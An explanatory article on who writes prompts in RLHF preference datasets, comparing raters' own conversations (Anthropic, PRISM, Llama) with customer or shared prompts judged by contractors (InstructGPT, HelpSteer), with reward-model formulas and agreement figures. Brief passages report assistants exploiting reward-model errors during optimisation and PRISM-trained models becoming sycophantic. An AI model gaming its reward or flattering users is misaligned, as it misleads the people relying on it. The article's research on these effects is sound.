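# Who writes the prompts in preference data: raters' own conversations compared with prompts collected from other people

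## How preference data is made, and who can write the prompt

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After its first training, mostly on text from the internet, such a model tends to carry on from a question instead of just answering it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this first training, gave George W. Bush's name and then ran on into fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

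Part of that further training relies on raters, usually paid, who compare two or more responses to the same prompt (the message a person sends to the assistant) and record which is better. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some papers call the raters labelers, annotators or crowdworkers. The prompts, the responses and the raters' choices together make up a preference dataset.

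In some datasets, raters write the prompts themselves, in conversation with the model. In others, the prompts come from customers or users, and raters see them afterwards. The choice affects how much the rater knows about what a good response would be, and how closely the prompts resemble what people ordinarily ask an assistant.

RLHF is now one of several training methods. Developers also train models on example answers and use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. According to Lambert, human preferences mostly shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

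### From one comparison to a trained assistant

Suppose a tenant drafts a 300-word email asking her landlord to repair the boiler. She pastes it into an assistant and adds "make this shorter". Requests like this are common enough, and the student prompts in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) include "make it shorter and more concise". The assistant produces two responses. Response A is 60 words long and includes a request for the repair by Friday. Response B is 140 words long and also includes the dates of two earlier complaints. A rater picks one, and this choice is called a comparison.

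Raters could score each response instead, but different people's scores are hard to compare. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, therefore chose pairwise votes for their public website, where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. Absolute judgments also drift over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million of the site's votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. The share of votes for "both are bad", an absolute judgment, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

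In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants rated responses by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Scores show how strongly someone prefers a response, and researchers can turn them into a ranking but cannot recover them from one. Kirk and colleagues accepted noisier measurements to get this extra information.

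No company can pay people to judge every response that an assistant produces in training. It therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.) The reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a number, the score. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard relation between scores and choices:

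$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. If the reward model gives the 60-word email 1.5 and the 140-word email 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a rater prefers the shorter email is 0.73. A difference of 2 would give 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions.

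To fit the scores, the developer penalises the reward model for each comparison by −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the response the rater chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the 60-word email and 1.31 if the rater chose the other. Each choice pushes on the gap between the two scores in proportion to 1 − P, so an unexpected choice pushes harder (0.73 against 0.27). If raters keep splitting 73 to 27 on the same pair, the gap that fits best is ln(73/27), or about 1. That gap is the same whether the split comes from carelessness, differences in taste, or different guesses about what the tenant wanted.

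OpenAI used the same relation for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions and presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The raters ranked several responses at once. Each pair in a ranking counts as one comparison, so ranking four responses yields six comparisons.

In the last step the assistant answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards answers that score higher. Bai and colleagues subtracted a small penalty from the score:

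$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \lambda D_{KL}$$

D_KL measures how far the assistant's responses have moved, statistically, from those of the model it started as, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. OpenAI added a similar penalty to keep the assistant from over-optimising against the reward model, which only estimates what raters would choose and makes errors the assistant can learn to exploit. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They optimised an assistant against one reward model and scored its responses with the other. The two models' scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, which suggests that some of the gain in score no longer reflected better responses.

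Prompts are used twice in this process, first in the comparisons and again in the last step, when the assistant is trained by responding to them. For the last step, Bai and colleagues used prompts from their workers' conversations and a larger number that a language model wrote after seeing about ten of the better human examples. OpenAI used only prompts from its customers at that stage. Whoever writes the prompts therefore influences both what the reward model learns to score and what the assistant learns to do.

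### What "better" means to a rater

Many developers take their standard from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear, concise attempt at the task and asks for details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information with a suitable degree of uncertainty and does not misrepresent its abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory content and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, such as building a bomb. Askell and colleagues called these criteria subtle, ambiguous and at least somewhat subjective, and expected them to conflict, most obviously when a user wants help with something harmful. Developers have handled the conflict in different ways. Bai and colleagues collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness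 separately and mostly let workers interpret the words as they saw fit, but told them that lying isn't helpful. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness in its training data, then asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

### Three questions about any preference dataset

"Human feedback" can describe arrangements that differ in who writes the prompt, who judges the responses, and whether the prompt writer is trying to meet a real need, complete a paid task, or attack the model.

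In a rater-authored conversation, the person who judges the responses also wrote the prompts. A collected prompt is one that somebody else wrote for their own purposes, and the person who later sees and rates it is a third-party rater.

The author's purpose is a separate question because two datasets can have the same answers to the other two questions and still teach a model very different things. Anthropic's workers wrote and judged their own conversations for both its helpfulness data and its red-team data. For the helpfulness data, they asked for assistance and picked the better response. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly so that its developers can find and reduce the failures. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) explains that for the red-team data, the workers tried to provoke harmful output and picked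 the more harmful response. The developers then trained the reward model to give that response the lower score.

| Data | Who wrote the prompt | Who judges | Why the author wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | A paid worker | The same worker | Paid task: ask the model for help |
| Anthropic's red-team data | A paid worker | The same worker, who picks the more harmful response | Attack, for pay |
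| PRISM | A paid participant | The same participant | Paid task, on a topic the participant chose |
| InstructGPT | Mostly OpenAI's customers; contractors wrote some | Contractors | Customers' own purposes; a paid task for the contractors' prompts |
| Chatbot Arena votes | A visitor to the site | The same visitor | The visitor's own purposes, without pay |

The votes in the last row are used in a public ranking of models. Chiang and colleagues fit them with the same logistic formula, but estimate one score for each model, whereas a reward model scores each response.

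The last column is the least certain because it describes the setting, and we can't tell from the setting why someone wrote a prompt. A paid worker may ask a question that has been bothering them all week. The customers in the InstructGPT data were using the Playground, a web page for interacting directly with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI left out data from customers who had built the models into working products. Some of the Playground customers may only have been trying things out. Visitors to Chatbot Arena know they are there to compare two models, so they might well write a test question instead of asking for something they need.

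### "Make this shorter", judged by its author and by a stranger

The tenant's request contains very little information. *Edit Recommendation* (2026), which studies whether language models can anticipate users' edit requests, uses "make it shorter" as an example in its instructions for an automated judge. The request counts as a single requirement, to shorten the answer, and the judge may not add anything about how to do that. This is a fair reading of the words, but it leaves open how short the email should be and what can be cut.

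The tenant picks the 140-word email because she thinks the dispute may end up before a tribunal and wants the dates of her earlier complaints on record. A stranger who sees only the draft and the request could sensibly pick the 60-word one because it is brief and still asks for the repair. With the scores from the earlier example, the tenant's choice pushes the reward model to narrow the gap between the two responses and the stranger's choice pushes it to widen the gap, though neither judge made a careless mistake.

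OpenAI told its contractors to do their best to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* still warns that raters' reading of a prompt could differ from what the user intended, since they did not write the prompts. Anthropic's workers typed their own requests, so they could use a simpler test. Their instructions told them to ask whether a response was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to "directly help me".

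Anthropic's workers typed requests because they were paid to. Bai and colleagues suggested, among other ideas, that they take some text from the internet and ask the model to summarise it in exactly two bullet points. A worker who does this knows their own intent and can say with authority which summary they prefer. But they may not need the summary for anything, so a missing date would hardly affect them.

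Raters who write their own prompts know what they wanted, while collected prompts come from people who were using the assistant for their own reasons. How much the choice between these designs affects the trained assistant depends on how often strangers misjudge what a prompt's author wanted and how far paid workers' prompts differ from those that assistants receive in ordinary use, both of which researchers can measure.

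## Conversations written and judged by the same worker

Anthropic's helpfulness data is among the most widely used collections of conversations written by raters. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the public release and found that more than 1,000 papers cited it and developers had trained more than 200 models on it. About 73% of the release consists of helpfulness conversations, whose main topics include cooking, history and holidays, and the rest comes from red-teaming.

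### One conversation at Anthropic

A worker types a message asking for help with a task, an answer to a question or a discussion, then sees two responses, from the same model or two different ones. The worker chooses the more helpful and honest response using a row of buttons that also records the strength of the preference. The chosen response stays in the conversation, and the worker writes a follow-up, sees two more responses and chooses again. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons.

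The workers' instructions include an example in which someone with a cat and a new dog asks how to introduce them. One sample response only asks for a more detailed description of the animals. Anthropic told workers that this was indirect, since the assistant could start helping without the description. It praised another response that suggests introducing the pets slowly, giving each its own safe space and seeing a vet or trainer if serious problems arise.

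Workers were supposed to press a button near the middle when two responses seemed equally good or equally bad. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons at the weakest preference setting and weighted the rest equally, so a worker who somewhat preferred one response influenced the reward model as much as a worker who found the other useless.

### Choosing workers by how they write

Anthropic recruited people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted only those with the site's "Masters" qualification. The researchers had earlier tried the general and international workforce and found the data noticeably worse in spot-checks, though they didn't study this systematically. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read these people's conversations and kept working with those whose dialogues were varied and sophisticated.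 They also hired freelancers on Upwork, whom they could pay by the hour. Eventually, about 30 selected workers regularly received the high-priority tasks and talked with the researchers on Slack.

Bai and colleagues selected these workers for their writing, without first checking whether their choices agreed with anyone else's. They conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge responses well, and writing was easier to check than judgment.

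The usual alternative is to give several raters the same items, including some that researchers have already labelled, and look for raters who often disagree with the rest. Anthropic tried something similar by having workers review one another's conversations. Workers who often discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because the choice between two responses was harder. Selecting for agreement would have penalised some of the people Anthropic most wanted to keep. Workers' scores for reviewing other people's conversations also matched poorly with researchers' spot-checks of the workers' own conversations. This counts somewhat against the conjecture, although the review scores were noisy.

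Bai and colleagues later judged about 320 comparisons themselves and agreed with the workers about 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, and Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor compared with similar projects. Because the sample was small, the figure could be off by about five percentage points either way. The samples came from a test set that mixed helpfulness and red-team conversations.

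The 63% figure measures how often the workers agreed with the researchers, not how accurate the workers were. The researchers hadn't written the prompts, so some of the disagreement may come from what they didn't know about a worker's request. Carelessness and close calls would also lower the figure, and the test can't separate these causes. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it was trained to predict the workers' choices. One possible explanation is that training on many workers' choices partly cancelled out their individual quirks. The model also had only the text to go on, as the researchers did.

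### Three tranches of data

The helpfulness data came in three tranches, about 118,000 comparisons in all, and Anthropic changed the assistant between them.

For the first 44,000 comparisons, workers talked to a model that Anthropic had trained to behave as though its prompt contained sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. For the next 52,000, the same kind of model generated several candidates for each response, most often 16, and a reward model trained on those first comparisons selected among them. For the last 22,000, workers talked to assistants trained by reinforcement learning, which Anthropic updated roughly every week for about five weeks.

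As the assistant improves, old comparisons between clumsy responses become a poor guide to which of two good responses is better. Later rounds of data collection added more high-quality examples. The workforce was also changing, and Bai and colleagues thought that the workers had probably improved during the project, which makes it harder to attribute all of the progress to the weekly updates. Anthropic also discouraged repetition, so workers who had done the task many times may have moved towards more esoteric conversations.

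### PRISM

Under Anthropic's design, a small group of workers did most of the writing and judging. If the 20 most prolific workers also produced 80% of the helpfulness comparisons, they averaged about 4,700 each. The median PRISM participant made 19, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a site that supplies research participants. They matched the UK and US samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 separate studies in other countries. The full group was still disproportionately white, Western and educated. In November and December 2023, participants completed a task that took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

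Each participant first completed a survey about their background and their experience with language models. They described their values in their own words and wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave. They also rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety.

The participant then held six conversations, two of each type:

- In an unguided conversation, they could talk about anything.
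- In a values-guided conversation, they raised something important to them, such as work, religion or family.
- In a controversy-guided conversation, they chose a subject on which people in their community or country would disagree.

The opening prompt went to four of 21 models, but participants saw fewer responses if a model failed or took more than 30 seconds. They rated each response with the 1–100 slider without seeing the number, so that earlier scores wouldn't anchor later ones. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, and participants rated two of its responses at each turn. They had to write at least one follow-up. The researchers asked them to vary the length of their conversations between two and ten turns, but many stopped after the second.

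At the end, participants rated the winning model on qualities such as fluency and helpfulness, rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice, and wrote a comment on the conversation. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations, with 27,172 messages from participants and 68,371 scored responses.

Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, to reduce how much participants had to read and to keep length from influencing their scores. PRISM therefore has little data on the longer responses that people often want, such as a full draft of a letter or a worked explanation.

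### What the two designs record

| | Anthropic's helpfulness data | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Responses at each turn | Two | Up to four at first, then two |
| Judgment | Which response is better | A score from 1 to 100 for each response |
| Strength of preference | Used only to drop the weakest comparisons | Kept as the difference between scores |
| Guidance on what "better" means | Instructions with examples | None |
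| Link to the individual rater | None in the public data | A pseudonymous ID and a survey profile |
| Reasons for the choice | Not collected | Ratings and a written comment for each conversation |

Suppose a PRISM participant scores four responses 84, 81, 40 and 12. The scores show that the first two were nearly tied. Anthropic's rules would either drop a choice between those two as too weak or count it as much as a choice between the first and the last. Small gaps may be noise, though, and Kirk and colleagues applied a tie threshold of 5 points when they used PRISM to rank models.

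Anthropic's public data doesn't link comparisons to workers, so outside researchers can't check how far a few prolific workers' tastes shape it. They can check this with PRISM, and can also compare participants' choices with what they said in a survey that they wanted. The importance participants gave a quality in the survey was only weakly related to how much they said it had mattered in a particular conversation.

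Both datasets have only one judge for each prompt, so when a choice looks odd, researchers can't tell whether that person has unusual tastes or had a reason that the prompt leaves out. PRISM allows a partial check because different people sometimes asked nearly the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences differed even among people whose prompts were this similar.

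### How one choice shapes the next prompt

Suppose the worker with the new dog chooses the advice to introduce the animals slowly. She might then ask how many days to keep them in separate rooms. If she had chosen the response that asked for a description, she might have written about a nervous terrier and an elderly cat. She writes her own messages in both cases, but their content depends on what the model offered and which response she chose.

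With two responses at each turn, eight histories could lead up to the fourth comparison. The dataset contains only the one made up of the responses the worker preferred (or, in the red-team data, the more harmful responses). In ordinary use, an assistant usually gives a single response, and a person who gets a poor one has to complain, rephrase or give up. Anthropic's helpfulness workers would have faced that situation mainly when both responses were poor, so their conversations probably contain fewer attempts to recover from a poor response.

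Comparisons from the same conversation also share an author and usually a subject. The 118,000 helpfulness comparisons come from only about 30,000 conversations, or about four comparisons each. Workers' choices don't seem to get much harder to predict as a conversation gets longer, though. Bai and colleagues' reward models were somewhat more accurate on the first comparison in a conversation than on later ones, but their accuracy stayed about the same from the second comparison on.

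In PRISM, the first choice has a larger effect. A participant who gives one model 71 and another 70 talks only to the first for the rest of the conversation, so the later responses resemble each other in style and content, and their scores are closer together. Most of PRISM's evidence about preferences between different models therefore comes from the opening turn.

### Later datasets of the same kind

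Meta used the same basic arrangement on a much larger scale for its Llama 2 models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two versions of the model. They marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta chose this simple comparison mainly because it allowed more varied prompts. It collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches, and the conversations averaged 3.9 turns, compared with 3.0 in Anthropic's data.

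Meta kept the strength of each preference and used it in training. It put a margin, m, into the usual penalty for each comparison:

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r - m)}}$$

Here r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and m grows with the strength of the preference. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher, a margin of 1 raises the penalty from 0.31 to 0.69. Training therefore pushes the two scores further apart when the preference is strong.

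Anthropic probably lost little by dropping its weakest comparisons. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when one response was marked significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time, barely above chance, when it was marked negligibly better or the annotator was unsure. For its next generation of models, Meta trained only on comparisons with the two strongest preference grades, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It also made the prompts more complex as the model improved.

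Llama 3's annotators could edit the response they had chosen, or tell the model how to improve it. The edited version ranked above both original responses. Anthropic had given its Upwork workers a similar option during the last tranche, though it affected less than 10% of that data. Without such an option, a worker who knows what she wants can only choose from the model's responses.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied how much this restricts what a preference dataset can capture. In their example, one person who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want a response that affirms their faith, while another might want a secular one. If every response on offer is secular, their choices can't reveal this difference.

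The researchers tested 21 models on everyday prompts and found that they mostly leaned towards the same secular, individualist values. When a model wrote four responses independently, the set included one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write all four at once, with diverse values, raised this to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to train models towards particular values using PRISM's opening prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replaced the human raters and picked the response that best fitted the chosen values. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses beat the versions they started from little more often than chance, while those fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses won about 70 to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well PRISM's participants judged their own conversations.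 It does suggest that the responses they chose between limited what anyone could learn from their judgments.

Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators judged four responses at a time and explained 44% of their choices in writing.

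Some of these conversations open with the annotator's own prompt and others with one the researchers set, and the annotator writes all later prompts. The set prompts let several people judge the same responses, and at least ten annotators did so for each of 2,582 prompts. But annotators start those conversations as third-party raters, and their follow-ups continue a request they didn't make. In a separate survey, 15,000 people judged responses to set prompts, and Zhang and colleagues raised the related concern that these people might have applied different criteria to their own prompts.

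### Testing PRISM's data on its own participants

In September 2025, nearly two years after PRISM, its participants could try models trained on their judgments. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 530 people from 52 countries who took part.

The researchers compared four models. One was an ordinary Llama model, and two were fine-tuned versions of it. They trained both versions on everyone's pooled PRISM judgments, and one also learned a separate representation of each participant's preferences. The fourth model had no extra training but received a written description of the participant. Participants wrote an opening prompt, saw a response from each model without knowing which model had written it, and picked one. They then talked to all four models side by side and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. They did this for PRISM's three conversation types and for a new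 one about emotional wellbeing.

| Model | Chosen after the first response | Rating compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with individual preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Fine-tuned on pooled judgments | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Two years later, the raters preferred models trained on data from their conversations, including on a subject that PRISM hadn't covered. Most of the benefit came from the pooled judgments. Learning each person's preferences added about 1.5 points to the ratings but made no significant difference to the final rankings. The researchers didn't train a model on strangers' judgments of the same prompts, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from having people judge their own conversations.

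Some of the fine-tuned models' advantage came from length. Their first responses were 71 characters longer on average, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that participants would choose a response by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, the model with individual preferences kept a significant advantage, but the pooled model's advantage shrank sharply. PRISM's 50-word limit evidently hadn't removed the preference for longer responses, since participants had tended to give longer responses higher scores even within that limit.

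Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic (they agreed too readily and flattered the user) and more likely to act like a friend. Participants rated responses with these traits higher. People who write their own prompts know what they asked for, but they may still reward flattery, and Kirk and colleagues worry about its long-term effects.

When shown the instructions they had written in 2023, 92% of participants agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Their judgments of particular conversations were less consistent. Participants gave their highest rating and their first-place ranking to the same conversation in only 68.8% of trials, even though they made both judgments in the same session. Some of the noise in a preference dataset therefore remains even when the person who wrote the conversation also judges it.

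GPT-4o was a poor substitute for the participants. The researchers gave it each participant's demographic details, self-description and instructions for AI models, and asked it to play that person. After reading the participant's actual conversations, it picked the same favourite as the participant 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it wrote its own side of the conversations, the figure fell to 32.3%, and it raised different topics from the participants.

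## Customers' prompts judged by contractors

OpenAI's data for InstructGPT is the standard example of paid raters judging responses to other people's requests. Most of the prompts came from customers, but contractors wrote the first ones because OpenAI couldn't collect requests to an assistant until it had one that people could use. Contractors' prompts also made up a fifth of those used to train the reward model.

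### Why contractors wrote the first prompts

GPT-3 could only continue text, so customers tended to phrase a request as the beginning of a document. One example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* is a list headed "Baby name ideas for a boy", which gives Alfred and Theo and leaves the third line blank for the model to fill in. Few customers simply typed an instruction. To get instructions, OpenAI asked its contractors to write three kinds of prompt:

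- Plain prompts could be about any task, as long as the tasks were varied.
- Few-shot prompts combined an instruction with several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets and the answers "Positive" or "Negative".
- User-based prompts covered uses that people had described when they applied to join the waitlist for OpenAI's API, the service through which developers use its models.

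For the user-based prompts, a separate contractor first read the applications and turned them into general tasks, leaving out anything specific to one applicant. Prospective customers therefore supplied the ideas for these prompts, while contractors supplied the wording and details.

OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on contractors' example answers to these prompts and released it in beta in early 2021. Customers could now type ordinary instructions, and OpenAI began collecting them.

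### From the Playground to the dataset

OpenAI took customers' prompts only from the Playground, where a notice told people that it might train on what they typed. It then prepared the data in four steps:

1. It removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that began with the same long stretch of text.
2. It kept at most 200 prompts from each user.
3. It divided the prompts into training, validation and test sets by user, so that nobody whose prompts were in the training set also appeared in the other two.
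4. It removed prompts containing personal information from the training set.

If a shop owner tested a set of instructions for writing product descriptions by submitting them 50 times, changing only the product at the end, the first step would remove most of these prompts. The remaining data is more varied but no longer shows how often customers made each kind of request. The cap of 200 probably affected few people, because customers in the reward model's training set contributed an average of 5.35 prompts each. That average implies about 5,000 customers.

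Dividing the data by user makes the test harder. If the shop owner's prompts were in both the training and test sets, a model could do well by learning her template. The last step may have removed some of the requests that depended most on a person's circumstances, such as the tenant's email about her boiler, which would probably include her name and address.

The share of prompts from customers differed greatly between the stages of training:

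| Stage | Contractors' prompts | Customers' prompts | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers written by contractors | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Training the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

The first row overstates how many different tasks the contractors invented, because OpenAI could turn a few-shot prompt with five worked examples into five training prompts, each showing four examples and asking for the answer to the remaining one. Contractors' prompts at this stage averaged 437 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 153 for customers' prompts, but the answers to them were less than half as long as the answers to customers' prompts. This would make sense if many of the contractors' prompts were long lists of examples that called for an answer of a word or two.

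### How the contractors judged

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a company that supplies workers to label data. It first tested whether candidates agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses to customers' prompts were better. The cut-off for both was about 75% agreement, though OpenAI didn't apply it strictly. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts and said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

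Anthropic had chosen its workers mainly for their writing, while OpenAI's test favoured people who read customers' prompts the same way its researchers did. Neither the contractors nor the researchers had written those prompts. Contractors could also ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI acknowledged that the resulting model reflected its researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'.

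For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted (it learned the particular examples instead of the general pattern) after a single pass through the data. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together and averaging their penalties:

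$$\text{loss for one prompt} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum \ln P$$

K is the number of responses, $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs, and −ln P is the usual penalty for each pair. Averaging over the pairs gives a prompt with nine ranked responses the same weight as a prompt with four.

Under OpenAI's guidelines for the final evaluations, a helpful response answers the question the customer meant to ask, even if they asked it badly, but doesn't invent facts about them. If a customer asks for a polite reply to an email, for example, the response shouldn't claim that the customer is busy now but free next weekend. In borderline cases, contractors asked themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help with the task.

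Some prompts gave contractors very little information about what the customer wanted. One of OpenAI's made-up but realistic examples is, in full, "start with where". Contractors marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous.

Contractors also had difficulty judging harm because they didn't know what a customer planned to do with a response. Toxic text would be harmful in a chatbot but might be useful to someone building a toxicity detector. OpenAI originally asked contractors whether each response was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation. Contractors instead answered narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant.

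### How often the contractors agreed

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them and kept their judgments out of the training data. That group agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening didn't produce unusually high agreement. For comparison, OpenAI cited an earlier text-summarising project in which researchers agreed about 73% of the time.

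Anthropic's researchers agreed with its workers on only about 63% of comparisons, but that figure measures agreement between a prompt's author and a stranger, while OpenAI's figures measure agreement between two strangers who have read the same text. Two contractors who both wrongly assume that the tenant wants the shortest possible email will agree with each other and reject the version she would have chosen.

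Most comparisons in the training data were each judged by a single contractor, because paying several would have cost more. To find out whether the reward model had mainly learned individual tastes, OpenAI divided its training contractors into five groups. It trained a reward model on the judgments of four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the groups they were trained on, and 69.6% of the choices made by contractors in the group left out. The small drop suggests that the models mostly learned preferences the contractors shared, but the test didn't measure whether customers shared them too.

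No model could have predicted every choice, because the contractors disagreed with one another. If they also agreed 72.6% of the time on the comparisons in this test, a model that always predicted the more popular response would have been right between 73% and 84% of the time. It would have been right 73% of the time if contractors were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, and 84% if they split 84 to 16 on every comparison.

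### What the win rates measure

OpenAI's best-known InstructGPT results come from prompts written by customers whose data it hadn't used in training. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 extra text to make it follow instructions, contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size.

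OpenAI checked whether these results depended on the prompts or the judges. Customers had written the test prompts for InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so OpenAI repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. It also had the unscreened group judge the responses. InstructGPT did well in both cases.

In all of these tests, a contractor chose on the customer's behalf. If contractors misread a certain kind of request, they would reward the wrong responses in both training and evaluation. They could prefer an assistant that had learned to cut every email to 60 words, even if the tenant would not. The win rates therefore show that contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses, but we have to infer that customers would have too.

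That inference seems fairly safe for the comparison with GPT-3, because GPT-3 more often failed to attempt the right task, and a stranger can usually recognise that. It is weaker when both responses are competent and the choice depends on what the customer needed.

Many of the API customers who wrote prompts build products for other people, whose satisfaction may have mattered more. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* warns that customers and their users can want different things. For example, a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. For most of the project, OpenAI also admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which skewed the group towards people in their networks.

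### Later datasets built from shared conversations

Researchers without a company's customer data can use conversations that people have shared publicly. NVIDIA moved to prompts from such conversations over the course of HelpSteer, a series of datasets it released for others to use.

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used 10,459 prompts, none of them from users. Scale AI wrote about half, and the rest were generated from templates. Raters scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

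About seven months later, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, took more than 95% of their prompts from ShareGPT, where ChatGPT users share their conversations. They removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code because their raters weren't qualified to judge them. They sorted the remaining prompts into about 1,000 topics, sampled equally from each, and gave extra weight to the most complex requests. The dataset therefore contains real requests, but rare topics and complex requests are overrepresented.

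About 29% of the samples are conversations with more than one turn. For these, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced ChatGPT's responses with ones from their own model, to avoid possible licensing restrictions. As a result, a follow-up may not fit the response before it. For example, if ChatGPT suggested three recipes and the user replied "make the second one without nuts", the replacement response might suggest different recipes, or only one, and the rater would still have to make sense of the request. In Anthropic's data and PRISM, each follow-up was written by someone who had seen the response before it.

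At least three people rated each response in HelpSteer2, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly about its helpfulness. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalises large differences more than small ones. Agreement on helpfulness rose during the project:

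| Stage of the project | Agreement on helpfulness (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 |
| After clearer guidelines and stricter quality control | 0.706 |
| After removing samples with large disagreements | 0.791 |

Part of this rise comes from selection. The researchers kept only the three ratings that agreed most, dropped raters who often disagreed with others, and removed about 10% of the samples. In all, they and Scale AI discarded about half of the ratings. Wang and colleagues recognised that raters who all understand the task can still disagree because their preferences differ.

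They also trained reward models from the same Llama 3 model on several datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is marked as better. The model trained on HelpSteer2 picked the marked response 88.8% of the time, compared with 73.9% for Anthropic's data and 66.1% for the first HelpSteer. The difference can't be credited to the users' prompts alone, because HelpSteer2 also had responses from stronger models and more raters per response than either of the other datasets.

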